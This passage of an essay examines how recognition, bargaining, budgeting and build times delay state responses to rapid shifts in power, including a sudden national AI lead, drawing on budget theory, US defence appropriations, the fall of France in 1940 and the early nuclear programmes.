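# Domestic decision delays and state responses to fast AI-driven shifts in power

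## Power shifts, balancing and the parts of a government's response time

When one state grows stronger quickly, other governments have to notice the change, agree on a response, fund it and then build what it requires. Most of the early steps happen inside a country, among ministers, parties, legislators and voters, and they take time even when the danger comes from abroad. International relations scholars study how states respond to a rising rival, while economists and public policy scholars, working mostly separately from them, study why governments act late. Artificial intelligence (AI) connects the two subjects by raising the question of whether, if one country's best AI systems pulled ahead of everyone else's within months, elected governments elsewhere could respond before the gap became too wide to close.

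A power shift is a change in how much one state can do to another, or withstand from it. A lost battle, a new weapon or a long period of faster economic growth can cause one. A state on the losing side of a shift can balance, which means building up its own strength or allying with others against the stronger or rising state. It can also bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger state, or take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop the rival's rise while that is still possible. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls it underbalancing when states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways".

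These courses need different amounts of time. Bandwagoning takes little more than a decision. Preventive military action takes a decision and existing forces. Arming takes longer because the government must build or buy the weapons, and an alliance requires two or more governments to finish deliberating at about the same time. A government that expects its own build-up to arrive too late therefore has a reason to consider the alternatives more seriously, including preventive military action.

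### Recognition, decision, funding, building

Response time is the time from the first clear sign of a power shift to a usable response. It has four stages: officials recognise the shift, they decide what to do, the legislature votes the money, and the response is built. The first three stages make up the decision lag. The last is the build time, which runs from voted money to working weapons, factories, institutions or AI systems.

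The division adapts one from Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). Friedman split the delay in acting against an economic disturbance into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Recognition is the first lag, decision and funding make up the second, and building corresponds to the third. Economists now usually call the delay before a policy is adopted the inside lag and the delay after adoption the outside lag.

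Friedman also compared delays across types of policy. A central bank can buy securities almost at once. A tax change takes longer, since officials must print forms and tell taxpayers what to do. He expected the longest delay before action in government spending on goods and services, the category that includes arming, because even well-planned projects take time to get under way efficiently.

Friedman argued that government spending is slow to start but should take effect quickly, because a government that buys something puts people to work almost immediately, though he called much of this analysis conjectural. This advantage doesn't apply to defence. A government that arms against a rival wants the finished weapon or the running data centre, and the jobs created along the way don't deter anyone. Balancing by arms is therefore slow both before the vote and after it, while the weapons or data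 centres are being built.

Friedman's worry about long lags also applies to government responses to a growing AI lead, but for a different reason. A late stimulus may do harm because the economy could already be recovering, while the problem with a late response to an AI lead is that the gap has widened since the response was designed.

The start of a government's response time is the hardest point to date. In E-International Relations' *Review* of Schweller's later book on the same theme, R. McKay Stangler objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose with hindsight, and finds Schweller's reply "never quite fully persuasive". The objection applies to any measurement of response time, because a historian who knows the outcome will find early warnings that make the government look slower. Counting from a dated public event, such as a weapons test or an invasion, reduces the problem, though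 officials may have had good reasons to read the event differently at the time. An AI lead may offer no such event, since a developer can keep its strongest system to itself. The recognition lag can also, in principle, be negative. Friedman pointed out that a government able to forecast accurately could act before the need arose, but he dismissed the idea because forecasters had a poor record.

### Veto players and bargaining

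After a government recognizes a power shift, several people usually have to agree on a response. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguishes institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, from partisan ones, the parties in a governing coalition. A single-party government on the British model has one veto player, while coalition governments and presidential systems have several. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, their positions move further apart, and each becomes more united internally.

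Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone accepts, or leave it as it was, but can never enlarge it. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its national income on defence. One coalition party would accept raising this to as much as 4 percent, and its partner to as much as 2.5 percent. The coalition can then raise spending to 2.5 percent at most. A third partner that is content with 2 percent would block any change.

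This theory explains how far policy can move, but not how long the move takes. Bargaining can cause delay because a party that is lukewarm about rearmament can trade its consent for something else, such as a tax cut or protection for social spending, and each trade needs meetings, drafts and often a vote. The theory also suggests that several veto players might move fast when a sudden threat makes existing policy look worse to all of them at once, because the set of changes they would all accept immediately expands.

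A threat does not always have that effect, even in wartime. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, $67.1 billion of it for the Department of Defense, mostly to cover the costs of the war with Iran. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Democrats opposed the request because they opposed the war, and that some asked why the department needed more when it had not yet committed money from the year before. It also reports that Democrats blocked the annual defence policy bill in the Senate in July, partly over cuts to non-defence programmes.

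Republican leaders turned to reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The other party could then no longer block the bill, but the move exposed divisions among Republicans. The administration had already asked for $350 billion in defence money through reconciliation, including about $103 billion for a category that covers AI and autonomous weapons. The House's budget plan allowed $60 billion. Some Republicans wanted more for defence, some wanted offsetting cuts, some disliked the voter-identification measures in the same package, and several senators did not want to fight over it before the November elections. In August the Senate postponed its vote until after the summer recess.

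Having many veto players can also be an advantage. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* says scholars tend to take for granted that governments with many veto players adapt slowly but commit more firmly. Firmer commitment would help an arms programme that must survive several elections. According to E-International Relations' summary, Schweller's book treats veto players as a reason democracies balance late, but whether democracies really react more slowly than autocracies is an empirical question.

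### One American defence budget, from plan to money

After a government decides how to respond, it still has to wait for a budget. The American defence budget is unusually well documented, and fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, is a complete example of the budget cycle.

The Pentagon typically starts work on a budget more than two years before the year in which it will spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Officials first write guidance on priorities. Each military department or agency then draws up a five-year funding plan, and budget staff turn the plan's first year into a request, which normally goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. Under the routine process, a need that officials first identify after one year's plans have closed must wait for the following year's plans.

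The later dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Planning starts, on the Pentagon's usual calendar |
| 2 May to 26 June 2025 | The administration releases its request in stages, about three months late |
| 18 July 2025 | The House passes its bill, 221–209 |
| 31 July 2025 | A Senate committee approves a different bill, which the full Senate never takes up |
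| 1 October 2025 | The fiscal year begins with no new money, and a partial shutdown follows |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap law reopens the department at roughly the previous year's funding |
| 31 January 2026 | The stopgap runs out and a second, shorter lapse begins |
| 3 February 2026 | Full-year funding of $839.2 billion becomes law, after a House vote of 217–214 |

The law came nine months after the first part of the request and at least 28 months after the usual start of planning. Most of the contracts for new work had still not been signed by then.

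While the stopgap was in force, the Pentagon could not use the new year's funds to begin research and development programmes or to raise the production rate of existing weapons, the two things a government would most want to do in response to a power shift. Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap, but someone has to request them and persuade Congress to agree. The delay in 2026 was not unusual. CSIS counts 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 as having begun under a stopgap or a shutdown. The same happened with the budget for fiscal year 2027. *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the House passed a stopgap that runs to 11 December 2026, and the full-year defence bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft in mid-November.

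The Pentagon has quicker ways to fund a response than the annual budget cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* describes a long-running dispute about the system. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that the process "requires two years or more in lead time" and hampers the adoption of digital technology. Defenders reply that the department can amend its request, ask for a supplement, or move money between accounts under powers that Congress has already granted. Recent funding supports their case. The Pentagon entered the October 2025 shutdown with $382.4 billion in uncommitted funds from earlier years, and a separate law of July 2025 had added $156.2 billion for defence, available until 2029. But the department can spend old money only on the purposes for which Congress voted it, so these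 routes help most with needs that somebody had already anticipated. A request outside the annual cycle also still has to get past the same veto players, as the supplement of June 2026 shows.

### Why budgets barely move and then jump

Most budget items hardly change from one year to the next, and a few change enormously. This pattern conflicts with an older view, which Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe and reject, that each year's budget starts from the last one, agencies share any increase more or less evenly, and spending changes gradually. Budget scholars who held that view would have expected slow, steady adjustment to a rising rival.

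Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, measured the pattern. They took the yearly percentage change in each category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2000, after inflation, and pooled the changes into one distribution. They did the same for laws, congressional hearings, newspaper coverage, elections and share prices. To compare the shapes they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

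k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] / [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

Here x is a single change, μ is the mean change and n is the number of changes. The fourth power gives rare extreme values a lot of weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher figure usually means a tall, thin peak of tiny changes and long tails of huge ones. The researchers found a kurtosis of about 85 for the money Congress authorises, 24 for statutes and 10 for stories in the *New York Times*. The figure for elections to the House of Representatives was under 4, close to the bell curve.

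Jones and colleagues attribute this to institutional friction. If a government responded to every signal in proportion to its importance, its policies would change as smoothly or as roughly as the world did. But in real institutions every decision takes effort, because people have to gather information, bargain, and carry out what they agreed. A signal below some threshold doesn't justify that effort, so nothing happens. Pressure builds up in the meantime, and when it exceeds the threshold, the correction is large. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction locks two plates of the earth's crust together while the forces beneath keep pushing, until the plates slip all at once.

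Their main example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress amended it substantially in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes over the next decade, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman pressed for reform, commissions recommended it and committees held hearings. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly increased the number of people covered. Spending grew by 3 percent in the year before the reform, then by 25 percent and 37 percent in the two years after it.

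Some of the friction arises, in the researchers' account, because people do not know they have a decision to make. Members of Congress introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, as other business took up their attention. Voters' attention is also limited, and elected politicians tend to follow voters. News of an invasion reaches the public within hours, but a change in relative AI capability shows up first in technical tests that few people read, so public pressure for a costly response may come late and then suddenly.

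The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Jones and colleagues concede. Kurtosis is so sensitive to extreme values that they had to drop changes of more than 1,000 percent. Congressional hearings were slightly more prone to sudden jumps than statutes, even though a hearing is much easier to arrange than a law is to pass. The broad ordering held up better. When the researchers fitted curves directly to the data, budgets had the heaviest tails. Baumgartner (2009) compares several countries and reports that in each, the institutions with higher decision costs showed the more extreme pattern.

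One odd result is that presidential executive orders had a kurtosis of just under 10, about the same as newspaper stories. An order needs only one person's signature. If friction is the right explanation, a government should be able to respond to a power shift in small, prompt steps more easily when the executive can act alone, for instance by restricting exports, than when it needs a vote on new funding. However, the finding concerns only the size of changes, and estimating how many months the quiet period lasts requires dated cases.

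### What a delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on what the rival does in the meantime. An AI lead is the distance between the best AI of one country and the best AI of another, and one can express it in months or as a ratio of capability. The ratio is easier to calculate with. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every A months and the follower's every B months. After a delay of L months the leader's capability has grown by a factor of 2^(L/A) and the follower's by 2^(L/B). Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the delay multiplies the ratio between them:

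2^(L/A − L/B)

If a leader's capability doubles every 4 months and a follower's every 8, then during a 12-month delay the leader's doubles three times and the follower's one and a half times. This multiplies the ratio of their capabilities by 2^(3 − 1.5), or about 2.8, and two states that began level would end the year that far apart. At the same rates, a 6-month delay multiplies the ratio by about 1.7, a 24-month delay by 8, and a 28-month delay, the length of the American budget cycle above, by about 11. These doubling times are only illustrative, since estimates of how fast AI capability grows differ widely.

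If A equals B, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same, however long the delay. A state with half its rival's capability that progresses at the same pace still has half after a ten-year delay. The absolute difference does grow, since 2 against 1 becomes 16 against 8 after three doublings. The harm from delay therefore comes from a difference between the two rates, not from fast progress alone. If A is 4 months and B is 5, a year's delay multiplies the ratio by only about 1.5.

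The same arithmetic shows that a lead measured in months can mislead, because there are two correct ways to measure it. After a year in the first example, the follower is at the level the leader passed 6 months earlier, but at its own pace it would need another 12 months to reach the leader's present level.

The formula assumes that both rates hold steady during the delay, but either could change. A follower can copy published methods or steal unpublished ones, which shortens B before its government has decided anything, and a leader can slow down if it runs short of chips or electricity. If the government's response only brings the follower up to the leader's pace, the ratio stays at 2.8 after the delay ends. To narrow the gap, the follower has to grow faster than the leader for some time.

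A state whose AI is 2.8 times as capable by some measure is not 2.8 times as able to coerce its neighbours. It has to turn the AI into weapons, intelligence or industrial output, and its rivals may have forces that AI does not easily counter, such as nuclear missiles on submarines. A small lead could also produce a large gain in power, for example if a modest edge in finding software flaws opened a rival's military networks. Some writers fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals, but the formula does not give the ratio at which a lead would become decisive. The leading state's government also faces delays, because its officials must understand what they have, agree on a use for it and get funding through a legislature.

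## The fall of France in 1940 and the responses in London, Washington and other capitals

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. By 22 June, when France signed an armistice, the strongest army facing Germany in the west had ceased to exist. *1940: Fulcrum of the twentieth century?*, by the British historian David Reynolds (1990), treats the fall of France as the turning point of the century. *The Dunkirk delusion* (Reynolds, 2020) compares it with the First World War, when France maintained a Western Front throughout. In 1940 the front collapsed in four weeks, and the Allies did not open another for four years.

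Some historians distrust such labels. The Second World War Research Group's *Conference Report* describes a 2016 debate over whether anyone can legitimately identify a fulcrum in hindsight. The label matters less than the dates for measuring response time. Few power shifts have been so sudden and public, and governments on several continents had to react to the same news at the same time.

### A battle lost in five days

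Germany won with fewer tanks and aircraft than the Allies had. Reynolds counts 2,439 German tanks against more than 4,200 Allied ones, and 3,578 German aircraft against 4,469. The German plan sent seven of the army's ten armoured divisions in a single thrust through the Ardennes forest, where the French line was weakest, and used the other three to draw the main Allied force north into Belgium, leaving none in reserve. For the first few days the tanks stood nose to tail on four forest roads, where Allied aircraft could have attacked them.

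German tanks reached the river Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May. French guns covered the crossing from the heights opposite, but French commanders rationed ammunition because they expected the Germans to need days to bring up engineers and artillery. German aircraft bombed the gunners through the next day while infantry crossed in rubber boats. Engineers built a bridge overnight, and by the morning of 14 May the tanks were crossing it.

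The American historian Ernest May made slow French decisions central to his explanation of the defeat in *Strange Victory* (2000). A review in the Jesuit magazine *America*, also titled *Strange Victory*, reports his estimate that orders from French headquarters took 48 hours to take effect. At that speed, an order sent when German tanks reached the Meuse would have taken effect on the evening of 14 May, about twelve hours after the tanks began to cross. A two-day delay might have done little harm in the slow campaign that both Allied armies expected.

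The Allies were also slow to recognise the breakthrough. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio transmitter at his headquarters outside Paris, and his staff were watching Belgium. They grasped the scale of the breakthrough only on 14 May. Winston Churchill, prime minister since 10 May, learned of it the next morning, when the French premier telephoned to say that the battle was lost. Ernest May, quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books, judged that the Allies "neglected to prepare for the possibility of surprise". Hitler had counted on some of this slowness. According to another review, the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, he saw the size of the opposing coalition as a weakness, because its members would have to consult one another across different procedures and languages.

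*Trying Not to Lose It*, a military study, argues instead that Gamelin's plan had doomed the defence before the attack began. The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Commanders can survive a bad plan if they change it in time, but Gamelin had sent his best mobile troops north and told Churchill on 16 May that he had no strategic reserve, so even with faster orders he would have had few troops to move.

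The *America* reviewer objects instead that May stops too early and leaves out the political struggle of June. Premier Paul Reynaud wanted to fight on, if necessary from outside mainland France. Marshal Philippe Pétain and the army's new commander, Maxime Weygand, wanted an armistice. Reynaud resigned on 16 June, and Pétain asked for terms the next day. France therefore made its last large decision of the campaign quickly. A decision to stop resisting can be quick because nothing has to be built first.

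### Ten months of responses

The table counts days from the German attack.

| Date | Day | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1940 | 5 | Churchill asks President Roosevelt for the loan of 40 or 50 old destroyers |
| 16 May | 6 | Roosevelt asks Congress for $1.18 billion and the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year |
| 22 May | 12 | Britain gives its government control over all persons and property |
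| 26–28 May | 16–18 | The British War Cabinet debates an approach to peace terms and decides to fight on |
| 10 June | 31 | Italy declares war on France and Britain |
| 15–17 June | 36–38 | Soviet troops occupy Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia |
| 21 June | 42 | Australia's Senate takes up a copy of the British powers |
| 19 July | 70 | Roosevelt signs the Two-Ocean Navy Act |
| 2 September | 115 | The United States trades 50 destroyers for bases on British territory |
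| 16 September | 129 | Roosevelt signs the first American peacetime draft |
| 22–23 September | 135–136 | Japanese troops enter northern French Indochina |
| 11 March 1941 | 305 | Roosevelt signs the Lend-Lease Act |

### London: a law in an afternoon

The British Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 a week after Churchill understood what had happened in France. Hansard (1940), the official record of debates, shows that the opening motion in the Commons came at 3.25 p.m. on 22 May and that the Lords started on the bill at 5.33 p.m. It became law the same day. According to the Australian Hansard, a minister who introduced a copy of the bill in Australia a month later told the Senate there that the two British houses had taken less than three hours in total.

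The act let ministers make regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the state's disposal. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a member of Churchill's coalition, told the Commons that the Minister of Labour could direct anyone to any work. The government would take over some firms entirely and tax their excess profits at 100 percent. A new council to coordinate munitions production would meet that night.

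Parliament could move this fast partly because the bill extended a law of August 1939, and Attlee reused word for word the procedural motion that had carried the earlier law through in a day. The bill was also short because it left almost everything to regulations that ministers would write later and Parliament could annul. James Maxton, an independent socialist, said that everything that mattered would be in those regulations, and that the government had been precise about seizing labour but vague about seizing property.

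Labour had also joined the government eleven days earlier, so the party most likely to resist state direction of workers was now proposing it. The bargaining that usually slows a coalition had shaped the terms. Attlee promised workers the normal rate for any job they were assigned, and said that employers who failed to restore suspended union customs after the war would lose government contracts. Several veto players had acted together under a sudden threat, as Tsebelis's theory allows.

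The bill's speed drew criticism. The Communist MP William Gallacher called it an attempt by the ruling class to conquer the working class. Herbert Williams, a Conservative, supported the bill but warned that officials had requisitioned 160 buses and similar vehicles the week before, and that the army had handled them so badly that 100 were already under repair (Commons Hansard). In the Lords, Lord Strabolgi complained that the bill was overdue and thought the public would have accepted it long before if told the truth. The decision lag was seven days from Reynaud's telephone call and more than eight months from the declaration of war in September 1939.

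The most important British decision needed no law. From 26 to 28 May the five members of the War Cabinet discussed whether to use Mussolini, who had not yet entered the war, to find out what peace terms Hitler might offer. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to explore the idea, and Churchill opposed it. Reynolds thinks later writers have exaggerated their disagreement, since Neville Chamberlain, the former prime minister most closely tied to appeasement, sided with Churchill. On 28 May Churchill won the backing of the wider cabinet, and Halifax gave way.

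British ministers decided with very poor information. On 26 May they expected to rescue between 30,000 and 50,000 men from Dunkirk. The final number, according to Atkin's *Defeat*, was 338,226, but they did not learn that until a week after the debate had ended. They did have a paper from the military chiefs, commissioned before the crisis peaked, on how Britain might continue if France fell. In it, the chiefs concluded that Britain could probably resist invasion as long as its air force and navy survived, but could not win without American help.

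### Washington: money first, then men and allies

Roosevelt asked Congress for more defence money six days into the campaign, and twice more within the next two months. His *Message to Congress on Appropriations for National Defense* (Roosevelt, 1940) lists requests for $1.18 billion on 16 May, $1.28 billion on 31 May and, on 10 July, $4.85 billion in cash and authority to sign contracts. These requests totalled about $7.3 billion, on top of the roughly $2 billion he had requested for defence in January.

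The following table gives the decision time for each main measure, from the formal request or the introduction of a bill to signature.

| Measure | Start | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arms request | 16 May 1940 | 13 June 1940 | 28 |
| Second arms request | 31 May | 26 June | 26 |
| Third arms request | 10 July | 9 September | 61 |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | 18 June | 19 July | 31 |
| Conscription | 20 June | 16 September | 88 |
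| Destroyers for bases | 15 May | 2 September | 110 |
| Lend-Lease | 10 January 1941 | 11 March 1941 | 60 |

Congress took nine months to pass the fiscal 2026 defence budget, counting from the first part of the request. In 1940 it approved much larger relative increases in defence spending in one or two months.

France's defeat sharply changed how much naval expansion Congress would accept. On 12 March, before the German attack, the House passed a modest shipbuilding bill by 305 votes to 37, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > House > Vote 115*. The bill did not become law until 14 June, the day German troops entered Paris. On 28 May the House approved a large expansion of naval aviation by 402 to 1, also according to Voteview. On 17 June, as France asked for terms, Carl Vinson, chairman of the House naval committee, introduced a bill for 84 more warships at $1.2 billion, according to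 *Bigger Navy and Army in U.S* in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The next day Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, told the committee that he wanted $4 billion and a fleet 70 percent larger. The committee agreed by 17 to 10, according to a cable in the same archive.

That became the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940). The June law had authorised 167,000 tons. Congress passed a programme about eight times as large in a third of the time, counting from each bill's House vote. Jones and colleagues found jumps of this kind in American budgets generally.

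Proposals to build ships and aircraft won support both from people who wanted to help Britain and from people who wanted to stay out of Europe and guard the Americas. Conscription and aid to Britain divided these two groups and took longer to approve.

#### The destroyers

The trade of destroyers for bases took the longest of all the measures in the table, even though it needed no vote in Congress. Churchill asked for the ships on 15 May. Roosevelt doubted that he could legally hand them over, and in late June Congress barred such transfers unless the head of the navy certified that the country did not need the equipment for its defence. Roosevelt was also running for an unprecedented third term that year.

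The solution was an exchange in which Britain would grant 99-year leases on bases from Newfoundland to the Caribbean, so that Stark could certify that the trade as a whole strengthened American defence. The attorney general, Robert Jackson, advised on 27 August that the president could conclude the deal as an executive agreement, without the Senate's consent. The two governments exchanged notes on 2 September. Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate, favoured helping Britain but attacked Roosevelt for bypassing Congress.

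The episode qualifies the earlier suggestion, based on the figures on executive orders, that a government can act promptly when one person's signature is enough. Roosevelt could sign alone, but he still had to worry about the courts, the Senate and the voters, and he spent three and a half months reducing those risks. Most of the ships were more than twenty years old and needed refitting, and few were of much use to Britain before 1941.

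#### The draft and Lend-Lease

Private citizens, not the administration, drafted the conscription bill, and a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman introduced it in the week France sought terms. Roosevelt waited until 2 August to endorse it publicly. Willkie backed the principle two weeks later, which made it much safer for members of both parties to vote for the bill. The House passed it by 263 to 149 and the Senate by 58 to 31. The first draftees reported in November, six months after the German attack.

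By then Britain was running out of dollars to pay for American weapons. Churchill explained the problem in a letter of 8 December, a month after the election, and Roosevelt responded with a bill allowing him to lend or lease equipment to any country whose defence he judged vital to that of the United States. The House passed it by 260 to 165 and the Senate by 60 to 31. The debate took two months, but the more important delay was the ten months between the German attack and the signature, during which Britain paid cash.

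Public opinion moved in the same order as Congress and at a similar speed. In Gallup's polls, support for compulsory military service rose from about half of Americans at the start of June 1940 to about two-thirds in July. The share who said that helping Britain mattered more than staying out of the war rose from around a third in May to a clear majority by the end of the year. The defeat of France persuaded Americans to arm and to help, but throughout the second half of 1940 more than eight in ten would still have voted against entering the war.

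That support could also erode. The draft law kept men in service for only twelve months, so the first of them were due to go home in November 1941. On 12 August 1941 the House voted 203 to 202 to keep them for up to eighteen more months. The vote was this close even though Germany had controlled France for fourteen months and had invaded the Soviet Union seven weeks earlier. If the extension had failed, the army might have lost many of its trained men just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although Congress could also have passed a shorter one. A government that decides quickly after a shock may have to win support for the same policy again a year later, when the shock has worn off.

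### States that joined the winner or helped themselves

Some governments responded to Germany's victory by aligning with it rather than resisting. Mussolini declared war on 10 June, once France was plainly beaten, to share in the spoils. This bandwagoning needed little preparation, but Reynolds notes that the Italian army was unready for war and that Hitler had to rescue it after defeats in Greece and North Africa. Romania, which had held a British and French guarantee since 1939, renounced it on 1 July and turned towards Germany.

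The Soviet Union occupied the three Baltic states in mid-June, took territory from Romania at the end of the month and annexed the Baltic states in August. Stalin's motives are harder to classify. He was seizing land that a pact with Hitler had assigned to him, at a time when nobody in the west could object. But he was also putting distance between Germany and the Soviet heartland, which is closer to balancing. On 31 July, Hitler ordered preparations to invade the Soviet Union the following year. According to Reynolds, the easy victory over France made German generals who had resisted his plans in 1939 far more willing to agree.

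Japan benefited from the fall of France because France, Britain and the Netherlands could no longer defend their Asian colonies. In June Japan pressed the French to close the railway that carried supplies from Indochina into China. In July it got Britain to shut the road through Burma for three months, and in September its troops entered northern Indochina. On 27 September it signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. Japan had acted within five months of the German attack on France, using forces it already had, while the United States had approved most of its defence money but received little of the equipment it would buy.

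### From votes to carriers

Stark's programme was expected to take five to seven years to build, according to the cable in Papers Past. Time's *NAVY* printed a schedule in which one aircraft carrier would be ready in 1942 and three in 1944. The shipyards beat that schedule. The *Essex*, lead ship of the main wartime carrier class, joined the fleet on 31 December 1942, but Congress had authorised it in 1938. The first carrier built under the Two-Ocean Navy Act was the *Lexington*. Its yard laid the keel in July 1941, a year after the law passed. The navy commissioned it on 17 February 1943, 31 months after a decision that had taken one month.

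Destroyers and aircraft came sooner. At Bath Iron Works in Maine, the *Nicholas*, one of the first of a new class of destroyer, took fifteen months from keel-laying to commissioning. A New Jersey yard that started a sister ship seven months later finished it in nine months. The United States had built 1,800 military aircraft in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*. Factories built about 6,000 in 1940, some 19,000 in 1941 and nearly 48,000 in 1942. In 1943, annual output reached the 50,000 that Roosevelt had called for in May 1940.

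American defence spending rose similarly, from 1.7 percent of national output in the fiscal year that ended in June 1940 to 5.6 percent in fiscal 1941, 17.8 percent in fiscal 1942 and 37 percent in fiscal 1943, according to the federal government's historical budget tables. By this measure, the fall of France roughly tripled the American defence effort within a year. Most of the later increase came after Pearl Harbor, so the response of 1940 does not account for the whole mobilisation.

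At the illustrative rates given earlier, a leader's capability doubles every 4 months and a follower's every 8. The ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 1.1 in the month that Congress spent on the Two-Ocean Navy Act, and by a factor of about 15 in the 31 months from the law to the *Lexington*. At Congress's 1940 pace, cutting a week from the debate would have gained almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining delay was in the shipyards.

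When new ships take years to build, a rival can also estimate how long it has to act before they arrive. The American response was fast enough to alarm Japan but too slow to deter it. Japan's naval staff put their fleet at about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 and expected the figure to fall to about 30 percent by 1944, as the new American ships arrived. This was one reason Japan attacked when it did.

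### What made a quick American response possible

The United States had a stronger economy than Germany and was, as Roosevelt told Congress in July 1940, "the greatest industrial nation in the world". About one American worker in seven was still unemployed that year on the usual estimates, and factories had spare capacity, so new orders could raise output without first taking people and machines from other work. British and French purchases had also begun to enlarge the aircraft industry before Congress paid for anything. A middle power that trails in AI, by contrast, would be trying to catch a richer rival, quite possibly while chip factories were already selling everything they could make. Extra money may then raise prices before it raises supply.

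Much of the planning was also finished. Vinson had been bringing naval bills to the House for years, and designers had already been working on the *Essex*. Roosevelt could revive an advisory commission on industrial mobilisation under a 1916 law, and the British had their 1939 act. Officials in both capitals mostly expanded what existed, and the two legislatures probably could not have designed it from nothing in the same few weeks.

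The decision times are also short because they are counted from 10 May. In his message, Roosevelt dated his warnings to January 1939, when he asked for what he called a minimum programme and Congress granted it. Counted from then, the United States took sixteen months to move from a minimum to a serious build-up, a period that included the German seizure of Prague and the invasion of Poland. A visible catastrophe ended the delay. Legislators could read in the newspapers that Paris had fallen, so they did not have to interpret a technical trend.

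Finally, the United States had time, much of it provided by other countries. Nearly nineteen months passed between Roosevelt's first request and Pearl Harbor. The Atlantic kept the German army away, and the British navy helped control the ocean. An official American account of 1944, GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, recalls that planners had to consider that Britain might lose its sea power and that Germany might take the Royal Navy's bases and shipyards. France had more tanks than Germany but no such protection, and it signed an armistice only nine days after the first American supplementary funding became law. Reynolds argues that if the War Cabinet had chosen in late May to seek terms, Roosevelt could never have persuaded Americans that Europe was their front line. The carriers would still have arrived in 1943, but they would have been used to defend the Western Hemisphere.

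## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the Soviet and British responses

After France fell in 1940, governments responded by building ships and aircraft and conscripting soldiers, which they already knew how to do. Responding to the atomic bomb was harder, because no other country had a working nuclear reactor when an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The United States remained the only nuclear power for the next four years.

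The Soviet Union and Britain both responded by building their own bombs, but Britain felt the shift in power later. Hiroshima alarmed Soviet leaders at once. Britain had helped the Americans make the bomb and expected to keep sharing the technology, but Congress ended the cooperation a year after Hiroshima. The dates in the table come from Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* and the British Academy's *Chronology*.

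| Step | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Event that called for a response | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | McMahon Act, August 1946 |
| Decision to build a bomb | 20 August 1945 | 8 January 1947 |
| First test | 29 August 1949 | 3 October 1952 |
| Time from event to decision | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Time from decision to test | 4 years | 5 years and 9 months |

After testing a bomb, Britain still needed time to build a usable force. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bomb in November 1953 but had no bombers that could carry it until the mid-1950s, so the whole effort took about nine years.

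### A Soviet decision in two weeks

Soviet researchers learned of the American and German nuclear programmes from a newspaper article in 1940, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary (1995) of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. In September 1941 a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. A year later Moscow issued the decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, reproduced by the Wilson Center), which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

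The Soviet nuclear effort stayed small during the war with Germany. Its physicists also could not get enough uranium for a reactor like the one in Chicago, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

The Soviet Union committed itself fully to building a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, but almost four years after the London report. Its leaders had good reasons to wait, since nobody knew whether a bomb would work and the German army was advancing on Moscow. Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and the end of the war that same month freed workers and factories.

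On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree that settled both the decision to build a bomb and its funding. It put a Special Committee of nine men under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of everything from uranium mines to the finished bomb (full text in the Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945). The committee had its own staff and an account at the State Bank. Its members included the head of the state planning agency, who allocated materials to the rest of the economy. Nobody outside could interfere in the work, or even ask about it, without permission from the top.

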